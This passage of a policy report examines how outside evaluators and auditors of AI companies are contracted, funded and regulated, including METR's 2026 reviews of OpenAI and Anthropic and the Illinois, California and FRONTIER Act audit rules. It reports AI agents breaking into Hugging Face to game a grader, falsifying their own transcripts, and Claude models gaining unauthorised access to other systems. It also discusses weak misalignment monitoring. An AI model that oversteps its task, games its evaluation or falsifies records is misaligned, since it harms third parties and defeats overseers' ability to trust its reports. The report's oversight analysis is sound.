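The contract terms behind most evaluation reports are unknown. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on advanced models, published by developers and outside evaluators between 2023 and 2025. Only three gave details of how the evaluators were chosen, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, and those details mostly concerned the people hired for human comparison tests. The reports by METR, Apollo Research and UK AISI in the sample all scored zero on this point. The scores measure disclosure, so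 a zero does not mean that a company interfered.

OpenAI is more open about the terms of its four pilots, but the pilots are more limited than its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. In September 2026 he pledged to give outside evaluators "employee-level" access. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and many safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of the promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but gives OpenAI credit for choosing credible evaluators without being forced to.

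### The pymetrics and HireVue audits

Two audits of hiring tools, both made public in 2021, show the benefits and limits of a good publication clause. The company pymetrics, which used computer games to assess job applicants, let researchers at Northeastern University inspect its source code and data. They concluded that its software applied the four-fifths rule correctly, and they also examined whether an employee could bypass that check. The contract let pymetrics remove proprietary information but not findings, and the researchers published their results as an academic paper.

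Critics mainly questioned the audit's scope and independence. The audit did not test whether the games predicted success at work, which matters to rejected applicants. Four pymetrics employees, including the chief executive, co-authored the paper. The publication terms protected the audit's findings, but Raji and colleagues objected that the company had helped choose what the audit would examine.

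The firm ORCAA audited one use of HireVue's software, ready-made assessments for people early in their careers. HireVue announced that the audit had found its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias. Alex Engler, then at the Brookings Institution, read the report and objected that it did not support such a broad claim. The audit had not examined HireVue's analysis of applicants' faces, which had attracted much of the criticism of the company. HireVue said it had stopped using that feature in new assessments.

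If ORCAA itself had been able to publish the full report, with a plain statement of its scope and without HireVue's legal agreement, readers could have spotted the gap more easily.

### Minimum conditions for evaluators

Evaluators have begun to write common terms. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, the AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce founded and chairs, published a standard called AEF-1 on 4 December 2025. AEF-1 includes a checklist on independence and conflicts of interest, and requires evaluators to publish a policy for disclosing vulnerabilities. In September 2026, the forum published an open letter after the leaders of several AI companies called for evaluators to work inside their companies. More than 100 people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

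The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) would let companies redact reports only through a process with a time limit. The acceptable reasons are protecting intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety. The letter also calls for narrower confidentiality agreements and protection from retaliatory lawsuits. OpenAI's pilot with Transluce meets some of the conditions:

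| Minimum condition | Terms of the Transluce pilot |
|---|---|
| No payment that depends on the findings | Met. Transluce accepts no payment |
| Several evaluators with different expertise | Met. OpenAI chose four organisations |
| Redaction with a time limit and for listed reasons only | Not met on the disclosed terms. OpenAI can request removal of any non-public information, and Transluce has disclosed no deadline |
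| Direct communication with the board | Partly met. Disputes start with OpenAI's staff, but Transluce can then approach the Safety and Security Committee itself |
| Protection from retaliation | Unknown. Transluce has disclosed no such term |
| Access equal to that of senior staff who assess similar risks | Not met |

The AI Evaluator Forum names Transluce, METR and the biosecurity group SecureBio as early adopters of AEF-1. All three are founding members of the forum, so the standard is still untested among evaluators who had no part in creating it. Adopting it requires them to disclose their terms, but does not require any company to offer better ones.

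In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1 leaves large gaps. Its checklist covers whether anyone on the team works for the company or a direct competitor during the evaluation, but not whether they did so last year or are discussing a job there. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and later contributed to a METR report that evaluated OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention his previous job. METR's later assessment of Anthropic included a person who was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the checklist truthfully recorded that nobody worked for both organizations.

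Neither case shows that METR changed a finding, and Bak-Coleman found both through public sources. But the gap is easy to close. The journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. Brundage and colleagues go further and propose cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors in either direction.

### Audit cards and standard contracts

Staufer and colleagues propose that every evaluation include an audit card, a structured account of how the evaluators worked. The card covers six subjects:

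- who the evaluators are;
- what they examined;
- how they tested it;
- what access, time and money they had;
- how the company chose and paid them;
- who reviewed the work, and how readers can ask for corrections.

In an audit card, evaluators justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. A card for the HireVue report would have shown immediately that the report covered only one use of the software. The card could also include an expiry condition, such as a major update to the model. None of the 20 reports that Staufer and colleagues examined included an expiry condition.

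Audit cards take time to complete, and readers may be unable to check them. Evaluators also cannot use a card to disclose a term that their contract keeps secret, so they need to negotiate the right to publish a card before they start the evaluation. Staufer and colleagues do not report that any organisation has adopted the cards. The AEF-1 checklist, which METR and Transluce already use, covers some of the same topics.

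Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop for the most obliging auditor. If every evaluator insisted on the same publication clause, for example, a company could not choose one with weaker publication terms. No standard contract is in general use. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes protocols for its four evaluators that cover scope, disputes, cooling-off periods and publication, but OpenAI, the company under assessment, is setting those rules. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by the evaluator Apollo Research, instead proposes that assessors try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims and report the results publicly. That would make it harder to satisfy a contract with an inconclusive report.

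### Money from somewhere else

Standard terms help less if the evaluator still needs the company's money. Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives, including payment by insurers, a fund run by a regulator and a levy on the industry. Insurers lose money when they underestimate a risk, so they have a reason to want accurate reports. However, Brundage and colleagues found little evidence on how well these models work and recommend none of them yet. The trial of environmental auditors mentioned earlier is encouraging, but factory pollution is easier to measure than the risks of a new AI model.

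Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund, with the first money coming through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. This would weaken the link between an evaluator's findings and payment from the company it evaluates, but the industry as a whole could still favour lenient evaluators if it controlled the fund. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* would instead have an independent organisation accredit evaluators and distribute their funding.

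Both are proposals, but some evaluators already work without company fees. UK AISI receives about £66 million a year from the British government, and charities support much of the work at nonprofits. Charitable money can also create conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Under all of these arrangements, the company can still withhold access from the evaluator.

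### Would companies stop cooperating?

Companies can reply that they give evaluators access voluntarily, and would show them less if they could not protect confidential material. The disclosed contracts partly support this. METR received sensitive information about GPT-5 under an agreement that required OpenAI's approval, and Transluce got access to an unreleased model on condition that it publish nothing about it. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes outside assessments as a supplement to companies' own, for use "where appropriate". A company that holds this view can decide that an assessment is not appropriate. Nobody has measured how much access evaluators would lose under stricter publication terms.

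But to protect confidential material, a company needs only the right to remove it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded this in September 2026, when he offered to let evaluators work inside the company and publish their findings. Anthropic would keep the right to redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. The pymetrics contract had set similar terms five years earlier, and pymetrics still gave its auditors access to its source code.

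Some critics object to letting companies redact evaluators' findings. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, as saying that a company reserving the right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". The legal scholar Lilian Edwards expects redactions to be political and commercial decisions. Chiodo's position is hard to defend for material such as security flaws or customers' data, which an evaluator should not publish anyway. Edwards's concern is more practical, because a company that judges its own redactions can call an embarrassing result proprietary.

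An outside check on redactions would address much of that worry without exposing any secrets. METR has done something similar by reading an unredacted safety document and telling the public whether the company's redactions were reasonable. A contract could give every evaluator the right to do the same, along with a short list of permitted reasons for redaction and a deadline for requesting it. A company could still refuse these terms and keep evaluators out, but it would have to explain why its secrets needed more protection.

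## Two outside reviews of AI companies in 2026

Two reviews published in 2026 show how negotiated terms work in practice. In August, outside researchers reported on an incident at OpenAI. In October, METR assessed Anthropic's argument that its models posed little risk of catastrophe. Both companies took part voluntarily and had the right to remove material before publication.

### The investigation at OpenAI

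In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Three outside researchers then had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven agreed questions, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), confirms Goyal and colleagues' summary of these terms and explains how the terms came about.

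Two of the investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, worked for METR. The third, Ryan Greenblatt, came from Redwood Research and worked for METR under contract. METR took no fee but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. That sum would pay for a complete audit at the lowest of Brundage and colleagues' four assurance levels.

OpenAI first agreed to two days at the end of July, then invited the team back twice in August after they raised questions about the data. On the first two visits, the team worked from about 285 transcripts, each a record of one agent's reasoning and actions, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied a much broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. If the review had ended after the original two days, the team would have had to publish from less than a quarter of these transcripts.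 The extra transcripts also allowed the team to correct some basic misunderstandings. For example, they had thought a term in the agents' messages referred to a phase of a project, when it was an agent's name.

The team also received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. The team could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems itself. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident, so neither the team nor OpenAI's own researchers could query it. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented the team from testing whether the model would behave the same way again.

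The seven questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI requested the question about the test. A day before the agreement, METR had published a list of topics for such investigations. The agreed scope left out three of them: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the company's response. The review was therefore mostly limited to the agents and left out many questions about OpenAI's own responsibility.

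### What the investigators found

METR concluded that about 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Earlier accounts had assumed that one or two agents were involved, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released.

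The test contributed to the agents' attack on Hugging Face. Many of its tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way, so the agents looked for ways to fool the automated grader, and they attacked mainly to learn how the grader worked. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their assignment and joined in anyway.

Some agents also tried to falsify their own transcripts to make it appear to the grader that they had solved their tasks honestly. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries. The entries the team found were small, obvious experiments, but METR could not rule out subtler ones. A company might delete or withhold its logs, but it is unusual for an auditor to find that the system under investigation has altered them.

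The team therefore checked how complete its evidence was by taking a random sample of 100 messages and searching the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on their main message board between 7 and 13 July. An auditor with only a company's summary of events could not have made this check.

Other evidence no longer existed. On 6 July OpenAI replaced the system agents used to leave messages, which it said erased the earlier messages. The agreed period began on 26 June, but the team saw only one transcript from before the replacement. They had to accept OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps between those dates.

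The team could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so it delegated most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors that the team did not catch for some time, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. METR noticed no lies in their analysis but was not confident that it would have detected any. METR calls its answers to the seven questions preliminary.

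### What OpenAI removed and what it disclosed itself

METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 quotations in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some figures and some information about how it had trained and used the main model. METR says that, apart from redactions marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

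OpenAI influenced the redactions, and METR also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to the company's comments. METR disclosed that it had worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this worry affected its judgement calls during editing and redaction. Brundage and colleagues had warned of this pressure to keep a company's goodwill. METR stands by its substantive claims.

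OpenAI published its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* on 26 August, the same day as METR's report. It describes the main model as an internal prototype that the company never intended to release. METR's report gives the same description but relies on OpenAI's statement for it, so the agreement between the two reports adds little evidence that the description is accurate.

OpenAI's report covers much that the outside team had agreed not to examine. The company did not know about the break-in until a week after it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). It had also missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) explains. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its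 claims, but OpenAI engaged advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings.

These admissions are embarrassing, which makes them easier to believe. But OpenAI decided how much to admit, and METR had no mandate to look for anything the company had left out.

### Why California did not require an incident report

Goyal and colleagues conclude that the break-in was not a "critical safety incident" that OpenAI had to report under SB 53, because the law defines the term so narrowly. It covers:

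- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, with the same high threshold as in the whistleblower rules;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

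Neither an intrusion into another company's computers nor the loss of control of hundreds of agents meets any of the first three definitions unless somebody is hurt or the damage is enormous.

The deception clause is less clear. The evaluation was designed to test hacking, but some of the agents also tampered with their transcripts, so a prosecutor could argue that the exception for evaluations does not apply. However, METR found that the agents wanted to fool an automated grader rather than OpenAI's staff, and the prosecutor would still have to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Goyal and colleagues' reading is probably right.

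Because OpenAI had no duty to report, it could choose whether to invite investigators and which questions they would answer. It could not control everything the public learned, since Hugging Face published its own timeline of the attack. METR used this timeline to partially check OpenAI's account. Hugging Face said it had cut off the agents on 13 July, which matched the transcripts. If an incident had stayed inside OpenAI, there would have been no outside account to check against.

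### METR's review of Anthropic

The outside review of Anthropic concerned a written argument rather than an incident. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with redactions, assesses several ways its models could contribute to a catastrophe. One section deals with misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that undetected severe misalignment is very unlikely to pervade a model's behaviour, and that its safeguards would probably prevent much of the possible harm. These safeguards include monitoring how the models behave when staff use them internally.

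Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They had no transcripts to search and could not check whether the report described Anthropic's tests accurately.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Their conclusion therefore becomes less reassuring as models grow more capable, whereas one based on effective training and safeguards may also hold for more capable successors.

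Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. A reassuring answer, even a correct one, provides little evidence that the risk is low if the method would probably have given the same answer when the risk was higher.

The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. These led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The conclusion that risk was low still held, because it rested mainly on what the models could do. But the examples gave the reviewers another reason not to rely on the safeguards if the models became more capable.

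Public readers can check only part of this. The redacted report sets out Anthropic's reasoning claim by claim, describes its monitoring in an appendix and lists limitations, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. An expert could therefore judge whether the conclusions follow from the published evidence. Outsiders can't check whether the withheld examples justify METR's lower opinion of the monitoring, so they have to trust METR, though it helps that Anthropic allowed an unfavourable finding it could have blocked.

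Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto the whole review and to redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing. During the company's pre-publication review, the reviewers made minor changes after its feedback, mostly to wording, but did not change any conclusion.

### How the two reviews compare

| | OpenAI investigation | Anthropic review |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Seven questions about the agents' behaviour; OpenAI's safeguards and response excluded | Anthropic's argument that the risk from misalignment was low, including its safeguards |
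| Time | Six days at OpenAI's offices, in three visits | A "relatively lightweight" review, published about two months after the risk report |
| Access | About 1,300 transcripts, the agents' messages and nine researchers, but not the main model | Anthropic's internal risk report only |
| Retained evidence | Published excerpts; the transcripts apparently stayed with OpenAI | At most a copy of Anthropic's report, with no test results of METR's own |
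| Redaction | OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms, and removed some | Anthropic could remove anything, and removed nothing |
| Publication | On the same day as OpenAI's own report | Subject to Anthropic's veto, which it did not use |

The team at OpenAI had much better evidence than the reviewers of Anthropic's report, but a narrower question. They could establish facts, such as the number of agents involved, and test whether their records were complete. The reviewers of Anthropic's report could consider safeguards, which OpenAI had excluded from its review, but they had to accept Anthropic's account of the facts. They could point out that the evidence was weak but could not gather more.

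Having to hand over raw records can lead a company to find incidents it missed, as happened when Anthropic responded to a separate request from METR. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, staff assembling transcripts for METR came across a set that the search had missed and found another incident in it, before METR had found anything. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious, as it reports in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

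Neither review left METR with much evidence of its own. The reviewers at OpenAI could not confirm who had given one agent its orders, because they added that detail after leaving the premises. They also could not repeat some of their early experiments on the full set of transcripts. If OpenAI disputed a finding next year, METR would probably need the company's permission to look at the evidence again.

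Anthropic's clean redaction record is less reassuring than it looks, because a company with a veto can allow moderate criticism and block the rest, and outsiders may never hear about a blocked review. However, Anthropic has tolerated harsher criticism than October's. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development. METR published its original review and an updated version, and explained the differences. But no public METR review has yet concluded that a company's models pose a high risk of catastrophe.

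METR carried out both reviews, and both companies agreed to work with it. Two cases cannot show how a less established evaluator would fare or what a reluctant company would do. They also provide little evidence on whether voluntary review makes AI systems safer. METR can criticise Anthropic's monitoring but cannot make the company improve it, and METR had no authority to examine whether OpenAI's repairs would work.

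### More access and more redactions

Anthropic changed its terms while the October review was under way. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff would get nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, and that Anthropic would have no veto over publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, an article for a Japanese news site. Jurkovic and colleagues had started too early to benefit from the new terms.

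METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, drew on deeper access to examine how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers advance faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

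On the same day, METR published a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers another part of the August risk report. METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning. Anthropic's managers can compare this judgement with the full evidence, while other readers have only METR's conclusion and a description of what is missing.

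Anthropic could have vetoed the October review but redacted nothing from it, perhaps because METR had seen little beyond a document written for assessment. In November, Anthropic could not veto METR's conclusions, but METR had seen far more material of commercial value, and much of it was never made public. An evaluator who negotiates only for deeper access may learn more but be unable to show readers why they should believe the result.

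## Laws that require or regulate audits of AI companies

METR reviewed OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 because both companies agreed. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year. California has passed two laws that regulate auditors but don't require companies to hire one. A bill in Congress would require more than Illinois and would override the Illinois audit requirement. These rules cover matters that evaluators have so far had to negotiate by contract, such as who keeps the evidence and who decides what to remove from the report.

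### The annual audit in Illinois

The act that the Illinois General Assembly passed takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its audit duty starts a year later. The duty covers large frontier developers, defined by the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's SB 53. A company that meets those thresholds later has 90 days to comply. Section 10(d) requires each developer to hire a third party annually but sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so a company could hire its first auditor in December 2028 and receive the report well into 2029.

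The auditor checks whether the company has complied with Section 10. That section closely follows SB 53's rules on safety frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of internal risks and misleading statements. The duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so the audit does not have to cover them.

The auditor also has to accept a company's safety framework largely as written, so a company that promises one weak test complies by running it.

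Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The act does not define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether free use of a company's models, which METR accepted from OpenAI, would count. The act also sets no waiting period before an auditor can take a job with the company. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety.

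The auditor has access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the act. "Materials" most naturally means documents and data. The act does not mention staff interviews or tests of the models, so a company might show the auditor its own test report but refuse to let the auditor rerun the test.

Section 10 allows only redactions that are necessary to protect certain interests. The auditor can still use the unredacted documents to check whether each redaction in the company's framework met that standard. METR has done this voluntarily for a company, and in Illinois it would be part of the auditor's job.

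The auditor's report must contain:

- a statement of whether the company substantially complied;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommended improvements;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the company has given senior staff responsibility and the power to carry it out;
- the names of the people who took part in the audit;
- their conflicts of interest, and the procedures for managing them;
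- the methods used and the nature of the information reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature.

The list does not include scope limitations. The auditor must describe the information reviewed but does not have to describe the information the company refused to provide. The auditor can, and probably should, describe that as well.

### Limits on notes and copies

The Illinois act lets a company impose security rules on its auditor to protect trade secrets, confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. The company may require the auditor to read documents on the company's premises. It may also restrict note-taking and the copying, keeping or removal of materials.

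But the same subsection requires the auditor to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Standards for auditing company accounts call for working papers detailed enough for another experienced auditor to follow the work. An auditor who isn't allowed to write anything down cannot produce them. Legislators seem to have assumed that working papers would exist, because the act exempts such papers from public records requests if they reach the state.

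A company could satisfy both rules by letting the auditor take full notes and store them, with copies of the key evidence, in a sealed archive at the company's offices. If the company banned notes altogether, the Attorney General could argue that it had not obtained the kind of audit the act requires. The act does not specify which rule prevails, and no court has had to decide.

The act requires the company to keep the unredacted audit report while a frontier model is in use and for five years afterward, but it does not require anyone to keep the evidence behind the report. If the Attorney General questioned a 2028 audit in 2031, the report might be all that was left. METR's team had a milder version of this problem at OpenAI, when it could not confirm one detail after leaving the premises. Keeping the evidence in a sealed archive would still leave the company with the only copy.

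### Who reads the Illinois report

The auditor gives the report to the company. Within 30 days, the company must publish a high-level summary and a copy of the report "with appropriate redactions". It must also send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and to the state's emergency management and homeland security agency.

Section 10(g) allows necessary redactions on the same grounds as SB 53, such as trade secrets and public safety, and likewise requires the company to describe and justify them.

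State officials therefore start with the same text as the public. They can ask for access to the report, but the company may redact that version too. The act gives officials no specific power to demand an unredacted report. It does exempt unredacted reports in the state's possession from public records requests, so legislators evidently thought officials might obtain one, perhaps during a lawsuit.

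Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test, before release, whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons. The auditor finds that one model went on sale nine days before its test was finished. The report must list this as a material deviation. The company can reasonably remove the test questions, which might help a terrorist. If it also removes the dates, arguing that they reveal how it develops products, the published report might mention only "a deviation in the timing of an evaluation". The Attorney General would have to decide from that phrase whether to investigate. The next year's auditor could read the full report and object to the redaction, but the objection would go to the same company.

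Only the Attorney General can sue under the act. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The listed violations include a company failing to have the audit done, to publish or transmit a required document, or to follow its own framework. Withholding a document from the auditor is not listed separately. An auditor who signs a false report faces no penalty under the act.

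### Registered auditors in California

California's AB 1405, which became law on 9 September 2026, regulates the people who carry out audits. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. An audit is covered if it assesses the controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs in order to comply with state law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the final text and the earlier drafts.

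The definition probably includes a check of whether a developer follows the safety framework that SB 53 requires, even if the developer asked for the check voluntarily. It probably excludes a test of how well a model writes computer viruses, unless the test is part of such a check. The law also appears not to cover academics who test a chatbot on their own initiative, because it defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses a system "on behalf of a third party".

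To register, auditors pay an annual fee and describe their services, certifications and procedures. The agency publishes this information with a registration number and a notice that the state does not endorse the auditor.

AB 1405 gives auditors no right of access, but it requires them to describe the limits of each audit, including "any material gaps in the evidence, information, systems, or access" available to them. If the hiring vendor in the earlier example withheld the logs of rejected applicants, a registered auditor would have to record this in the report. The Illinois act has no such rule.

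AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the audited company the report and the documentation needed to support its results. The bill does not require anyone to publish the report or send it to the state. It does not prohibit publication either, so whether the report can be published depends on the contract between the auditor and the company. The statement about missing logs might therefore reach only the company that withheld them.

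California has much stronger rules on keeping evidence. The auditor must keep the report and its supporting documentation for at least ten years. A regulator or court could examine the basis of a 2029 audit in 2038, if it had the power to demand the documents. This rule also gives auditors a reason to refuse a ban on copying. If one audit served both states' laws, an auditor who accepted the strictest security rules that Illinois permits could be unable to keep the records that California requires.

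AB 1405's independence rules forbid anyone working on a covered audit to seek, negotiate or accept a job with the audited company during the audit. This addresses the gap on job talks that Bak-Coleman found in the AEF-1 checklist. Auditors also may not review their own work, or assign to the audit anyone who worked for the company on the same subject in the previous 12 months. Licensed accountants can satisfy most of these requirements by following their profession's rules.

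AB 1405 also bars an audit firm from stopping or punishing an employee who tells the Attorney General, the Labor Commissioner or the registry that the firm has broken the auditing law. This whistleblower protection does not cover an employee who reports that the audited AI company is hiding a danger.

### How the drafts of AB 1405 changed

An earlier draft would have imposed a duty of confidentiality on auditors. They could have disclosed a company's confidential information only with its written permission or in a few other situations:

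- to comply with a subpoena or summons that a court could enforce;
- to defend themselves in a case brought by the company;
- to answer an official inquiry from a state or federal regulator;
- to consult another registered auditor or undergo a professional quality review;
- to sell or merge their practice, under a confidentiality agreement;
- where another law specifically allowed it.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), an analysis of the draft, explains that these limits would protect the audited company. Under them, the auditor of the hiring tool could have explained the age penalty to an investigator who asked about it, but would have needed the vendor's permission to report it unprompted.

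Legislators dropped the whole section. This removes a legal obstacle to disclosure but gives auditors no right to disclose. A contract can still impose the same secrecy, or stricter secrecy without the exceptions. Accountants must also still follow their profession's confidentiality rules.

The final law also added the duty to disclose gaps in access, which is one of its most useful provisions. But the draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after finishing the audit, and the final law bars this only during the audit. The final law also drops the express ban on knowingly making material misrepresentations in an audit report, and it takes effect two years later than first planned.

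### Voluntary verifiers

California enacted a companion law, SB 813, on the same day. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) contains its text. By 1 January 2028, the Government Operations Agency must develop criteria for designating some auditors as "independent verification organizations". These auditors will have to show expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and independence from the companies they assess. Companies may pay them market rates, but not fees that depend on the result.

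The agency must also create procedures for suspending or ending a designation. It must consider breaches of professional standards, misrepresentations in audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts doubt on the organisation's integrity or competence.

Each designated organisation will send the agency and the Legislature an annual report. The report must summarise the organisation's standards and methods, and describe changes in its governance or funding that affect its independence. The organisation may redact the report on much the same grounds as an AI company in Illinois, and must keep the unredacted text for five years. The report does not have to include anything about the companies the organisation has assessed.

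SB 813 does not require any company to hire a designated verifier. Earlier versions would have given companies substantial legal protection for doing so. The first would have given a company a defence against claims for injury or property damage if a state-approved body had certified its AI. A later version would have presumed that a certified company had taken reasonable care unless the claimant proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit under the identified standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case.

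The change helps injured people, who will not have to overcome a certificate that the company paid for. But it gives companies less reason to use the system. A cautious company may still want the evidence, and customers or insurers might ask for it.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, does not require an independent audit. Some published summaries say it does, probably because an early version of the bill included an annual audit. Like SB 53, the amended act requires a large developer only to describe its use of outside evaluators, so a developer could comply by disclosing that none took part in assessing a model. *A view from DC*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, likewise describes compulsory audits as the main difference between the Illinois law and those of California and New York.

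The EU's voluntary Code of Practice is stricter about outside evaluation. Signatories with systemic-risk models agree to have qualified independent evaluators test each one, with two exceptions. They can skip this step if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already passed assessment. They can also skip it if they searched early enough for qualified evaluators and found none, but they must then allow for the extra uncertainty when they judge the risk.

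The company includes any available reports by these evaluators in the model report it sends to the AI Office. The Code makes this subject to existing confidentiality obligations and lets evaluators keep control over publishing their findings. These two conditions can conflict, because an evaluator who has signed a strict confidentiality agreement may be free to withhold its findings but not to publish them.

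The Code is more specific about testing after release. Signatories agree to give selected evaluators free access to their most capable models on the market. They also promise not to sue these evaluators for publishing if the evaluators act responsibly and follow the company's procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. That procedure normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days.

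Evaluators under the Code assess the risks of a model, whereas auditors in Illinois check whether a company keeps its promises. An evaluator might discover that a model can help with a cyberattack but never learn that managers ignored their own release procedure, while an auditor might discover the ignored procedure but not the cyberattack risk.

### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would combine both kinds of assessment. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill with four colleagues on 23 July, according to Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). In early September it was still before two House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

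The bill divides large companies into two groups by their revenue and spending on AI over the previous three years:

| | Large developer | Very large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue over three years | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| AI development spending over three years | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Duty | Annual compliance audit | The same audit, and continuous assessment by a licensed verifier |
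| Main question | Did the company follow its framework? | Are the framework and safeguards good enough? |

The spending test would catch a well-funded laboratory with few customers, which the Illinois revenue threshold would miss.

Much of the compliance audit provision copies the Illinois text, including the permitted limits on notes, but auditors would also get timely access to staff, records and systems. The company would still publish a redacted report, but it would have to send the unredacted text to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. An official could then see whether the developer in the biological weapons example had removed the dates of its late test.

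The licensed verifiers would have stronger powers. Companies could impose only security rules that were "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and the verifier would have to report any material limit on scope or access. Each assessment would proceed as follows:

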